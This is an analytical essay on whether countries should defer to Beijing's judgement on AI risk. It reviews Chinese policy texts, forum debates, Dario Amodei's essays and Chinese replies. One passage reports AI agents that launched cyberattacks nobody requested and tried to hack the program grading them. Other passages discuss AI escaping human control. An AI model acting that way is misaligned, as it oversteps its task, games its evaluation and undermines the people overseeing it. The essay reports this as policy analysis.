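# Deferring to the Chinese Government on AI Risk and Technology Policy: The Case For and Against

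## What deference would mean and what Beijing proposes

Deferring to China on artificial intelligence would mean that other countries adopt the Chinese government's judgement, in place of their own, about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. A country could defer on everything, or only on specific questions such as which models are too risky to release. "Beijing" here means the government and the Communist Party leadership that directs it. Chinese scientists, companies and citizens may hold different views.

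The question arises now because two countries lead in AI and their leaders talk about its risks very differently. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, at the Shenzhen summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), Trump said that the United States opposed regulation that would stifle the technology and would not allow it. Someone worried about AI who heard only those two remarks could well conclude that Beijing is more careful than Washington.

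The contrast is smaller than it looks, though. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump also said AI had "some bad elements" which needed careful management, and that Xi urged the same gathering to adopt AI more widely. The Chinese account of their meeting did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

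A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that developers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Chips matter so much in this dispute because they supply compute, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports Beijing's complaint that American export controls on chips hold its companies back. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot take it back. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, although Trump now uses the word, or "SI" for short, for advanced AI in general. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

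### Five forms of deference

The weakest form of deference is to treat Beijing's view as evidence. Suppose a Chinese state laboratory reported that a new open-weight model could help a beginner make a pathogen. Kenya's health ministry might raise its estimate of the danger and ask for the test results. On a strict definition this is hardly deference, since the ministry still decides for itself.

Copying Beijing's rules goes further. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) mentions Chinese rules on model filing, content moderation and data compliance. It also describes a framework that three Chinese agencies released on 8 May 2026 for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own. A country with few AI regulators could translate the agent framework into its own law with much less drafting, and could still amend or repeal it later. But it would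 also adopt choices that Beijing made for its own reasons, which may have little to do with anyone else's safety, particularly in content moderation.

A government that accepts Beijing's agenda keeps its vote but lets Beijing decide what is voted on and how it is worded. This could happen in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, or at any summit that China hosts. Before the Shenzhen meeting, China was seeking support for an APEC statement that linked wider use of AI with safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, then announced that members had reached an important consensus, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's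 ex-UN envoy says* (2026). A government that cared mostly about limits on frontier training might accept such an agenda and spend the meeting discussing data flows instead.

Next is a veto over dangerous steps. For example, American and European companies would need Beijing's approval to begin a training run above an agreed number of FLOP. If Washington could also block Chinese training runs, the veto would be a bargain between equals. A veto held only by Beijing would let Chinese labs continue while everyone else waited for permission.

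Finally, a country could follow Beijing's judgement outright. If Beijing concluded that American labs should stop and Chinese labs should continue, a deferring Washington would shut its labs and let China take the lead. Someone could consistently accept that outcome if they thought the winner's caution mattered far more than its nationality and were confident that Beijing was the cautious one.

These forms differ in what happens when the two governments disagree. A country that uses Beijing's view as evidence follows its own judgment, and so does one that copied Beijing's rules, once its legislature changes them. A country that accepts Beijing's agenda gets its way only on the issues that are on it. Under a one-sided veto, other countries must accept Beijing's refusals but can still refuse to build something that Beijing thinks harmless. Under outright deference, they lose that option. A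 veto can therefore only add caution for the countries under it, whereas outright deference also passes on Beijing's mistakes when it is too permissive.

Beijing has proposed versions of the weaker forms. At the White House in September 2026, Xi suggested that the two countries exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This was a request for a hearing, which any government could grant. Beijing also offers to write rules jointly. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency included joint development of rules and standards among the eight initiatives in a plan, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). On the same day, the country's internet regulator and other organisations proposed common international standards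 for AI agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). WAICO is in effect an agenda supported by a secretariat.

Beijing does not ask for a one-sided veto or for obedience in any of its main policy texts. Outsiders rarely call for full deference either, and those who support Beijing's approach generally hold a milder position. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand praised China's contribution to AI governance and expressed confidence in WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). This is support for an institution and its agenda, not for deference to Beijing. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, the journalist Lim (2026) describes Beijing's own aim as an equal role in setting international AI standards, which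 is well short of a leading one.

### What the official texts ask of other states

Four texts set out most of Beijing's position, and they mix commitments with aspirations. A commitment specifies who will do what, and how much or by when, so that others can later check whether it was met. Aspirations are usually worded with "should".

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for partners in the Belt and Road programme, China's overseas infrastructure scheme. Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023) reports a Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying that it drew up "blueprints" for international discussion and rule-making. Within days, China had sent it to the UN Secretary-General. So Beijing meant it from the start as a draft for the world, but the text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global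 AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is short and general. On safety, Beijing asks states to promote a system for testing and assessing AI according to tiers of risk. It asks developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also asks major countries to be prudent about military AI.

In the Initiative, Beijing also asks AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and asks that nobody use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep other countries from developing AI, a description that fits the American chip controls well. A state that endorses the whole Initiative therefore takes a position on export controls as well as on risk, though a government could reasonably trust Beijing on one and not the other.

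The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) followed on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points, after innovation, industry, infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy and technical standards. The role of the United Nations is eleventh. Under safety, the plan calls for timely risk assessment, a testing system, exchange of information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace AI services. Many of its sentences begin "We need to", where "we" means everyone. The plan sets no deadline and no threshold above which a model counts as dangerous, and it does not assign any body to check compliance.

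In the twelfth point, Beijing encourages the leading AI countries to build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments. This comes closer to deference than anything else in the four texts. If Brazil accepted a Chinese laboratory's results for a model instead of running its own tests, it would be substituting the laboratory's judgement for its own on a specific question. The arrangement would be narrow and reciprocal, and Brazil could end it. But its value would depend entirely on the quality of the Chinese tests, and the Action Plan contains no method for assessing that quality.

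Firm commitments arrive with Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the speech with which he opened the same conference on 17 July 2026. Over five years, he said, China would:

- offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars;
- develop AI application centres with six groupings of states: the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional blocs of South-East Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC);
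- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings.

These can be counted in 2031, but they are all things China will give, and none restricts what a Chinese lab may train or release.

The speech's remarks on safety are aspirational. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control", but he did not say who would write the measures or what would trigger them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it only out of duty. Arcesati was more doubtful about what the words mean. "Controllable",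 a standard term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A foreign government that endorses "AI under human control" would want to know which meaning it is endorsing.

The newest of the four is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which diplomats submitted in July 2026 to the first plenary meeting of a UN body on the security of information technology. Much of it is about cyberattacks, and Beijing asks states not to sabotage each other's power, water, transport and financial systems. On AI, Beijing asks them to promote global standards and a global system for testing how risky large models are. It also wants governments, not private companies, to do the governing. These requests, too, are phrased as what states "should" do, and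 they have no deadlines.

### Digital sovereignty

Deference is an awkward subject for Beijing because the position paper also contains the principle of "digital sovereignty", under which each country has the right to choose its own path in developing AI and its own AI products and services, and nobody should force it to take sides. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents this as the successor to "cyber sovereignty", the ministry's earlier principle for the internet. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), Beijing uses the phrase to mean something closer to a right to be left alone by other governments, whereas Europeans mostly mean control over their own infrastructure and data.

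Taken literally, this doctrine rules out any demand for obedience. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others", and made no exception for China. A Chinese action plan on AI ethics from the same month likewise calls on countries to develop approaches that suit them, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). A government may still decide to follow Beijing, since that is itself a sovereign choice. But anyone who argues for a one-sided veto or outright deference is asking for more than Beijing officially does.

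But Beijing also wants common rules. Xi called in Shanghai for a global framework "at an early date", and the position paper proposes worldwide testing standards. Such standards would have little force if every state could ignore them, but making them binding would stop some states from following the path they chose. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, faces the same problem in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026). Xiao finds it understandable that countries regulate AI according to their own political systems, but warns that global governance cannot succeed if each of them builds an entirely separate rulebook.

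Beijing's 2023 Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, so no government would have rules imposed on it. But any participant can block a rule, so the rules will be about as strict as the least willing government will accept. Judging by Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, they will not be very strict.

Another answer is to treat technical and moral questions separately. The Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quotes a scholar named Xin, who argues that value alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values, must deal with universal technical risks but should also respect cultural diversity. On this view, countries would share technical rules and set their own moral ones. That seems sensible, but the two are hard to separate. A model's ability to copy itself to another server is plainly a technical matter, while its freedom to criticise the government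 is considered a question of values in some countries and of censorship in others. A regulator could treat both as matters of keeping AI "controllable".

It is also unclear whether Beijing would honour the principle when it disliked the result. Developers in Taiwan are building a language model on local government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting them. But Beijing does not accept that Taiwan has any sovereignty to respect, so its attitude there is weak evidence of how it would treat Kenya or Kazakhstan.

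For most countries, the attraction is more likely to be commercial. China benefits when countries have the right to choose their own AI products, because Chinese products are cheap and popular. ChinaTechNews, citing figures from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, says this popularity gives China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology. If she is right, a government could exercise full digital sovereignty, without deferring to Beijing's judgement, and still end up running its public services on Chinese models.

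## The case for deferring

The case for trusting Beijing grew out of a separate debate about whether American labs could slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. People who doubted the last step had to explain why China might slow down, and some of their explanations are also reasons to trust its judgement.

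Much of this discussion took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, a related site where AI risk has long been a topic of interest. Few participants specialise in China, and some say that they don't.

### "A better steward"

In early 2023 DMMF, a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for evidence that China would build AGI if Western organisations stopped. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. DMMF doubted that China would build it, because the country had trouble obtaining advanced chips and little record of cutting-edge research, and because powerful AI might threaten the Chinese Communist Party and its ideology.

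The first two reasons are about China's capabilities, and they have become less convincing. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals. These reasons would not have supported deference anyway, because not building AGI is no sign of wisdom in a country that is unable to build it.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has taught for a Chinese university but says he is no China expert, replied that China might choose not to race. He wrote that its leaders already seemed worried about global catastrophes such as climate change, and that Xi emphasises humanity's shared vulnerability in his idea of a "community of common destiny". He thought China increasingly saw itself as a wise elder restraining a reckless young America, and had shown no general interest in expansion. Miller concluded that China "might actually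 be a better steward of our global safety" than the United States, at least in developing AI.

Miller argued that America could safely slow down, and he did not suggest handing Beijing any decisions. But if he was right about China's motives, other governments should at least give China's warnings some weight.

### Does Beijing fear a shared catastrophe?

Some of Miller's evidence for this was thin. He mentioned Chinese science fiction films, such as *The Wandering Earth*, in which China saves humanity after other nations have failed. But Hollywood has made many films in which America saves the world, and they are a poor guide to American policy.

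Another forum user, who had spent almost a decade in China, disagreed strongly. The user thought Beijing worried about global risks no more than any other government, but gained from appearing to. The user called its restraint "sour grapes", arguing that China was nowhere near deploying anything significant and so could praise caution without giving anything up. The user predicted that if China were closer to AGI, its leaders would promise to lead the world into a prosperous future full of it.

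That prediction was about half right. Chinese labs are much closer to the frontier than they were in 2023. Xi does promise developing countries the benefits of AI, but as Chinese models have improved, his warnings have become more specific and now include loss of control. These warnings are still only statements, though. Chinese labs also still trail the best American ones, so a limit on frontier training would hold back American labs more.

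Restraint that required a sacrifice would be better evidence. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, the host Nathan Labenz points out that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. A country that put racing to AGI above everything else would presumably have bought all it could get. An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 makes the same point about the H200, another Nvidia chip. It adds that Beijing has publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies want to replace with AI, which makes AI less profitable to adopt. The essay also compares investment in 2025, when private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI and $285.9 billion into American AI. Even with $56 billion of Chinese government money, the highest estimate the author found, the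 Chinese total is less than a quarter of the American private figure.

These facts make it hard to believe that Beijing is racing to build AGI regardless of cost. But they do not show that it is afraid of AGI. China may have refused the chips to protect its own chip industry, as the June essay acknowledges, and investment may be low because capital and chips are scarce. A government that had never thought much about superintelligence would behave much like one that was terrified of it, but only the terrified government would be worth consulting about the danger.

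There is also some evidence of complacency. According to The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. Otago Daily Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) covers Beijing's preparations for such an escape, but officials can prepare and still be complacent. If they are sure they can switch a system off, they will practise doing so and may worry less about whether to build it.

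Labenz's conclusion is more modest than Miller's. He says that he would not want to live in Xi's China and does not rule out a hidden agenda, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who cites China to justify their own reckless plans. This is reasonable, because people who describe AI development as a race benefit from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the race story to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. However, someone can reject that story completely and still see no reason to defer to Beijing.

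### Would Beijing exploit other countries' restraint?

Governments that stop at Beijing's request have to trust it not to use the time to dominate them. Miller thought China was unlikely to do that. He expected it to take Taiwan sooner or later, but saw no sign of expansion like Japan's across the western Pacific in the 1930s.

Arjun Panickssery makes the same case at greater length in *China Derangement Syndrome*, a LessWrong post. He separates three fears that he thinks American writers blur together:

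- China will overthrow Western governments.
- China will become so rich and prestigious that other countries copy its system.
- China will make its own government impossible to overthrow.

Panickssery considers the first unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while America has more than 700. China has one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, and spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share. It also promises unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first.

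Panickssery also claimed that China had never attacked a country that did not border it. Commenters pointed out that the Ming admiral Zheng He had invaded Sri Lanka, and one added that a country could conquer much of the world by attacking only its neighbours. Others complained that the post did not mention Taiwan, which dominates chip manufacturing. Since 1949 the People's Republic has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. A defender replied that the last of those wars ended before he was born, and that American wars had killed more people.

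Panickssery himself raised a more serious problem. In 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, and would soon have seen it dismantle European empires. A commenter cited the Chinese maxim "hide your strength, bide your time", and argued that while a country is weak, nobody can tell whether it is peaceful or just waiting until it is stronger. This matters more for AI than for most technologies, because superintelligence might give its owner far more power than any state has had, and China's record under ordinary constraints is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

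Defenders of China fairly point out that the same doubt applies to America, which has already had decades of great power in which to show how it behaves. But this is a reason to be wary of both governments, and it supports a mutual veto, under which a step goes ahead only if every party agrees, much more than a veto held by Beijing alone.

### The wise elder and the Chinese forum

Miller's picture of China as the responsible elder resembles the one Beijing promotes. *From solo to symphony* (2026), an article in the state publication China Today, presents Xi's July speech as an offer of international cooperation instead of one country acting alone. The critic who spent a decade in China had already objected that Beijing wants foreigners to see China as older and wiser, and that this idea comes partly from Western orientalism.

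A flattering self-image could still have some effect, because a government that tells its citizens it is the careful power will be embarrassed by a disaster in one of its own labs. But the embarrassment depends on people hearing about the disaster. The best-known reply to Miller was about this kind of openness. Another forum user asked him whether people on a Chinese forum could honestly discuss the reverse claim, that the United States might be a better steward of global safety than China, without fear of consequences. The user also asked where the public debates were in China about the party's own use of AI, including its collection of biometric data from Uyghurs.

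Miller answered from his teaching experience that the list of forbidden topics was short, mainly criticism of the party and Xi, along with the Uyghurs, Tibet and Taiwan. He was confident that people could discuss AI risk freely, and gave the example of Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing-based technology celebrity who speaks on campuses despite criticising some government policies. He also argued that Western universities have their own taboos, and said he had found it less trouble to teach behaviour genetics and intelligence research at a Chinese university than at an American one.

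This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese researchers cannot discuss AI risk. Tse says that Concordia AI has counted about 31 groups in China that have published several papers on AI safety. But the forum user asked about criticising the steward, which this answer does not address. Miller himself lists criticism of the party among the forbidden topics. If other countries followed the party's judgement on AI, the most useful thing people in China could tell them would be that the party was getting it wrong, which is also what those people would find hardest to say.

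### Whose AGI would be worse?

In April 2025 the debate moved on to what each government would do with AGI. In a short LessWrong post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of a great power. A citizen of neither country, he asked whether anyone had justified the assumption that American AGI would be better than Chinese AGI. He added that if the intelligence of the governing class mattered, the Chinese leadership seemed well ahead.

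The most enthusiastic answer in favour of China came from a commenter called sammyboiz, who argued that American productivity gains had gone to the very rich for fifty years, and that Beijing, which keeps its capitalists under control, would share the wealth from AGI more equally. Jackson Wagner doubted this. He credited Xi with a sincere interest in equality, but pointed out that Xi also opposes "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give money to consumers during downturns. He thought that if AGI took their jobs, American voters could change their country's direction within a few years, while Chinese citizens might never get the chance.

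Another commenter, Afterimage, defended the question on bleaker grounds. Afterimage argued that both governments would take control of AI once it became powerful enough, and that people who were neither American nor Chinese could expect little from Trump or Xi. Afterimage still slightly favoured America, mainly because Trump would leave office. Mitchell Porter doubted that much about the outcome could be predicted from either political system, since neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers was written with godlike agents in mind.

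Erich Grunewald's objection is the most relevant to deference. He expected AGI development under Beijing to be less transparent, so the world would be less likely to hear about near-accidents and reckless decisions. He also thought that people are usually choosing between AGI in America alone and AGI in both countries, or between a longer and a shorter gap between the two countries, and only rarely between American AGI and Chinese AGI.

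If Tomás B. is right that nobody can show Chinese AGI would be worse, a citizen of Brazil should be indifferent about who wins and has no reason to support a reckless American race. But indifference is not a reason to follow either government, and some forecasts, such as *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, predict that a party-dominated future would be considerably worse. A government could also use an obedient AI generously and still be careless enough to build one that disobeyed it.

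### Trusting the party's fear

The LessWrong essay of June 2026 addresses that second danger and makes probably the cleverest argument on Beijing's side. After hearing Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, discuss the subject on a podcast, its author concluded that the party's obsession with keeping power could be an advantage. The party would see a superintelligence that answered to nobody as a threat much like an invading army, so the more obsessed with power someone believes the party to be, the more reason they have to trust it to prevent a rogue AI.

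This version does not depend on films or slogans, or on Chinese leaders caring about anyone but themselves. It also gives Beijing a reason to act early, whereas the author expected Washington to be reluctant to interfere with private companies until there was a public outcry.

However, a party that wants to keep power will also want AI that helps it do so. One respondent to DMMF had already asked why Chinese leaders would see an AGI they controlled as a threat, given how much they rely on AI to preserve their power at home. The danger is that they wrongly believe they control a system, because their ambition would then push them towards building it.

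The June essay also raises Chernobyl as a worry. In an authoritarian system, officials who notice a problem may ignore it because nobody wants to report it. A worried employee at a Chinese lab could warn superiors in private but would probably suffer for warning the public. The party's fear helps only if bad news reaches the top. The essay's author ultimately thought that China would not win, and that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one, but still leaned slightly towards America as a citizen of one of its allies.

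If the argument works, it supports giving Beijing a veto over systems that might escape control, but not trusting Beijing's approvals, because the party could easily approve a system that was safe for itself and bad for everyone else.

### Steward by default

By the summer of 2026, some observers thought the question was largely settled because the United States had withdrawn from AI governance. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York Magazine article that ChinaTechNews republished in August, describes the July conference in Shanghai as the moment when China seemed to have become AI's "default steward". An American scholar of AI policy told the writer there that the United States had completely ceded the governance agenda.

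According to the article, many AI researchers saw America as the more responsible power under Joe Biden. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, American officials came ready to discuss frontier risks, but the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls. Trump then took office and discarded existing federal rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the AI scientist Stuart Russell found almost no discussion of safety. More than a dozen participants in informal talks between Chinese and Western experts said that China's reputation for responsibility grew faster after Trump's return. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in frontier training, reportedly said he could have written the safety part of Xi's Shanghai speech himself.

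China also already has AI rules in place. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, criticises a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the American lab Anthropic, for democracies to build a system of AI governance and then seek agreements with China. She objects that China already has an extensive system of assessment, filing and technical standards. Labenz judged China's testing requirements for consumer products stronger than anything in American law, though about equal to what the leading American companies were already doing.

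The argument from default is attractive because it requires only that China be present, not that it be wise. But the same article calls Chinese regulation inadequate because it concentrates on harms to consumers, children and businesses and does little about frontier risks, where a steward would matter most. An article in War on the Rocks, an American national-security publication, argues that Beijing can gain diplomatically even if its engagement is mostly performance, and that Chinese guidelines build in the party's political preferences. It recommends that Washington help write the rules.

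The argument from default depends on American absence, so it would no longer apply if that absence ended. It also assumes that only the United States and China could lead. The European Union has its own AI law, which a government that wants stricter rules could copy. At most, American absence is a reason to attend Beijing's meetings and work from its agenda until someone offers a better one.

### The best version of the argument

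No single writer puts all of this together. An argument built from the strongest parts might run as follows:

1. If people lose control of an advanced AI system, every country suffers, including the one that built it. This supports listening to any government with evidence about the danger.
2. Beijing has a selfish reason to prevent this, because the party would lose power too. This supports listening to its warnings in particular.
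3. Beijing can restrain its own companies and has sometimes put other goals ahead of AI progress. This supports studying its rules and perhaps copying some.
4. Washington is not offering stricter international rules. This supports accepting Beijing's agenda for now.
5. Building an uncontrollable system is a much worse mistake than delaying a safe one. This supports a veto.
6. Beijing would not use other countries' restraint to dominate them. A veto that only Beijing holds depends on this.

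Therefore other countries should take Beijing's warnings seriously and let it block the most dangerous training runs.

The case for a veto rests mainly on the fifth premise, which is not specific to China. When several labs can each go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem that theorists call the unilateralist's curse. Giving almost any cautious party a veto would help, and Washington or Brussels could hold it as well as Beijing could. So the argument best supports a mutual veto that also covers Chinese labs. Exempting those labs requires the sixth premise, which has the weakest evidence.

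The case for outright deference also depends on Beijing usually being right when it says a system is safe. Neither Miller nor the June essay defended that premise.

The conclusion also has very different implications for different countries. Kenya has no frontier training runs to stop, so it could grant Beijing a veto over them without giving anything up or changing anything. The veto would matter only if Washington accepted it, and Washington is probably the government least likely to do so.

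## The case against deferring

Hardly anyone proposes deferring fully to Beijing on AI, so critics of its AI diplomacy seldom discuss the idea directly, but four of their complaints count against it. Human rights campaigners say that a government that censors and watches its citizens would write global rules that support censorship and surveillance. Dario Amodei and others fear lasting Chinese dominance. Some analysts think Beijing talks about safety mainly to catch up and to weaken American controls. The Trump administration objects to letting any outside authority, including China, decide AI policy.

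### Censorship in the rulebook

In July, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) asked policymakers to approach US-China cooperation on AI with "clear-eyed caution". It pointed out that Chinese regulations require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and that people who criticise AI surveillance have faced censorship and reprisals.

Chinese censorship could spread abroad without anyone planning it. Suppose that Brazil accepted Chinese safety certificates, and that a single certificate covered both whether a model helps people build weapons and what it says about politics. A Brazilian company's model might fail because it described the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and the company would then have to retrain it or go without approval.

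A September blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is a small example of the problem. Liu predicted that AI would lead either to communism or to something like *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a corporate dystopia. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he cut short his description of communism because he worried about the censors. Even so, he does not want American companies to control the most advanced AI, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it to everyone openly and cheaply.

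*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, gives a broader warning. It argues that Xi is trying to export norms and technical standards that ignore human and political rights, and that developing countries should not be fooled by the offers of training and technology. The article also notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries took it up, and even some that wanted binding rules did not support it. If governments can reject Beijing's drafts that easily, its AI drafts are less dangerous than the article suggests. But a government that had agreed to defer would have given up its freedom to reject them.

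The objection is much weaker for narrow dangers. Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen doesn't restrict anyone's political rights, so a government could adopt Chinese tests for that and leave out the ones for political content. HRF asks for caution about cooperation but does not tell governments to refuse it. Some cases would be harder. For example, Beijing's 2023 Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, which an official could apply to a foreign power's fake accounts or to a dissident's newsletter.

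### Amodei and the American lead

Amodei has made the most prominent version of the argument about power, although he was writing about how fast American labs should go. In January 2026 he called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue even if democracies slowed down, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

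By 12 September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI now does so much of the work of building its successors that progress has sped up sharply since the summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

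He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab with employee-level access, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to their pace. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to how outsiders could verify that each side was keeping its promises.

Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, both quote the passage, which runs roughly as follows:

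1. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.
2. Those projects will run the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which American companies are "carefully preventing".
3. Even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

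Amodei therefore wants the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

If he is right, a veto held only by Beijing would be reckless. If the American lead were nine months and Beijing asked American labs to stop for two years, Chinese labs would be ahead within a year, even if Beijing had made the request out of caution. The argument is much weaker against milder forms of deference, such as Washington reading Chinese safety reports, because these don't give anyone a military advantage.

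Anthropic had made a similar case in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, America keeps a commanding lead, and democracies set the rules and have their best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other, China catches up, authoritarian governments shape the rules, and the best models make it possible to automate repression. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with the idea that the contest will be decided within two years. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date has moved. But a slip of a year or so is a small error, especially given how much faster AI has progressed since. It matters more whether the first country to build such AI would keep its advantage.

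### Beijing's answer

China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Amodei, however, runs a company and was writing on his personal website.

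None of this addresses whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Guo said that all parties should work together, but he gave no reason to think China would not exploit a lead and named no limit Beijing would accept on its own labs.

The better replies came from outside the ministries. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. Past arms-control agreements between rivals, which Amodei could cite in reply, usually gave each side something. He is asking China to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind, and a Chinese official who shared all of his fears about AI might still refuse.

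In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. The adviser admits that the study was about the public and not the leaders who would negotiate.

### Lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the claim that a Chinese lead would bring Chinese domination is mostly assertion. Different countries might lead in model benchmarks, cyber defence, robotics and manufacturing. Drones require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains as well as AI. A lead would matter if, say, Chinese systems could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could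 not detect or repair. A higher leaderboard score would matter much less, and might disappear with the next release.

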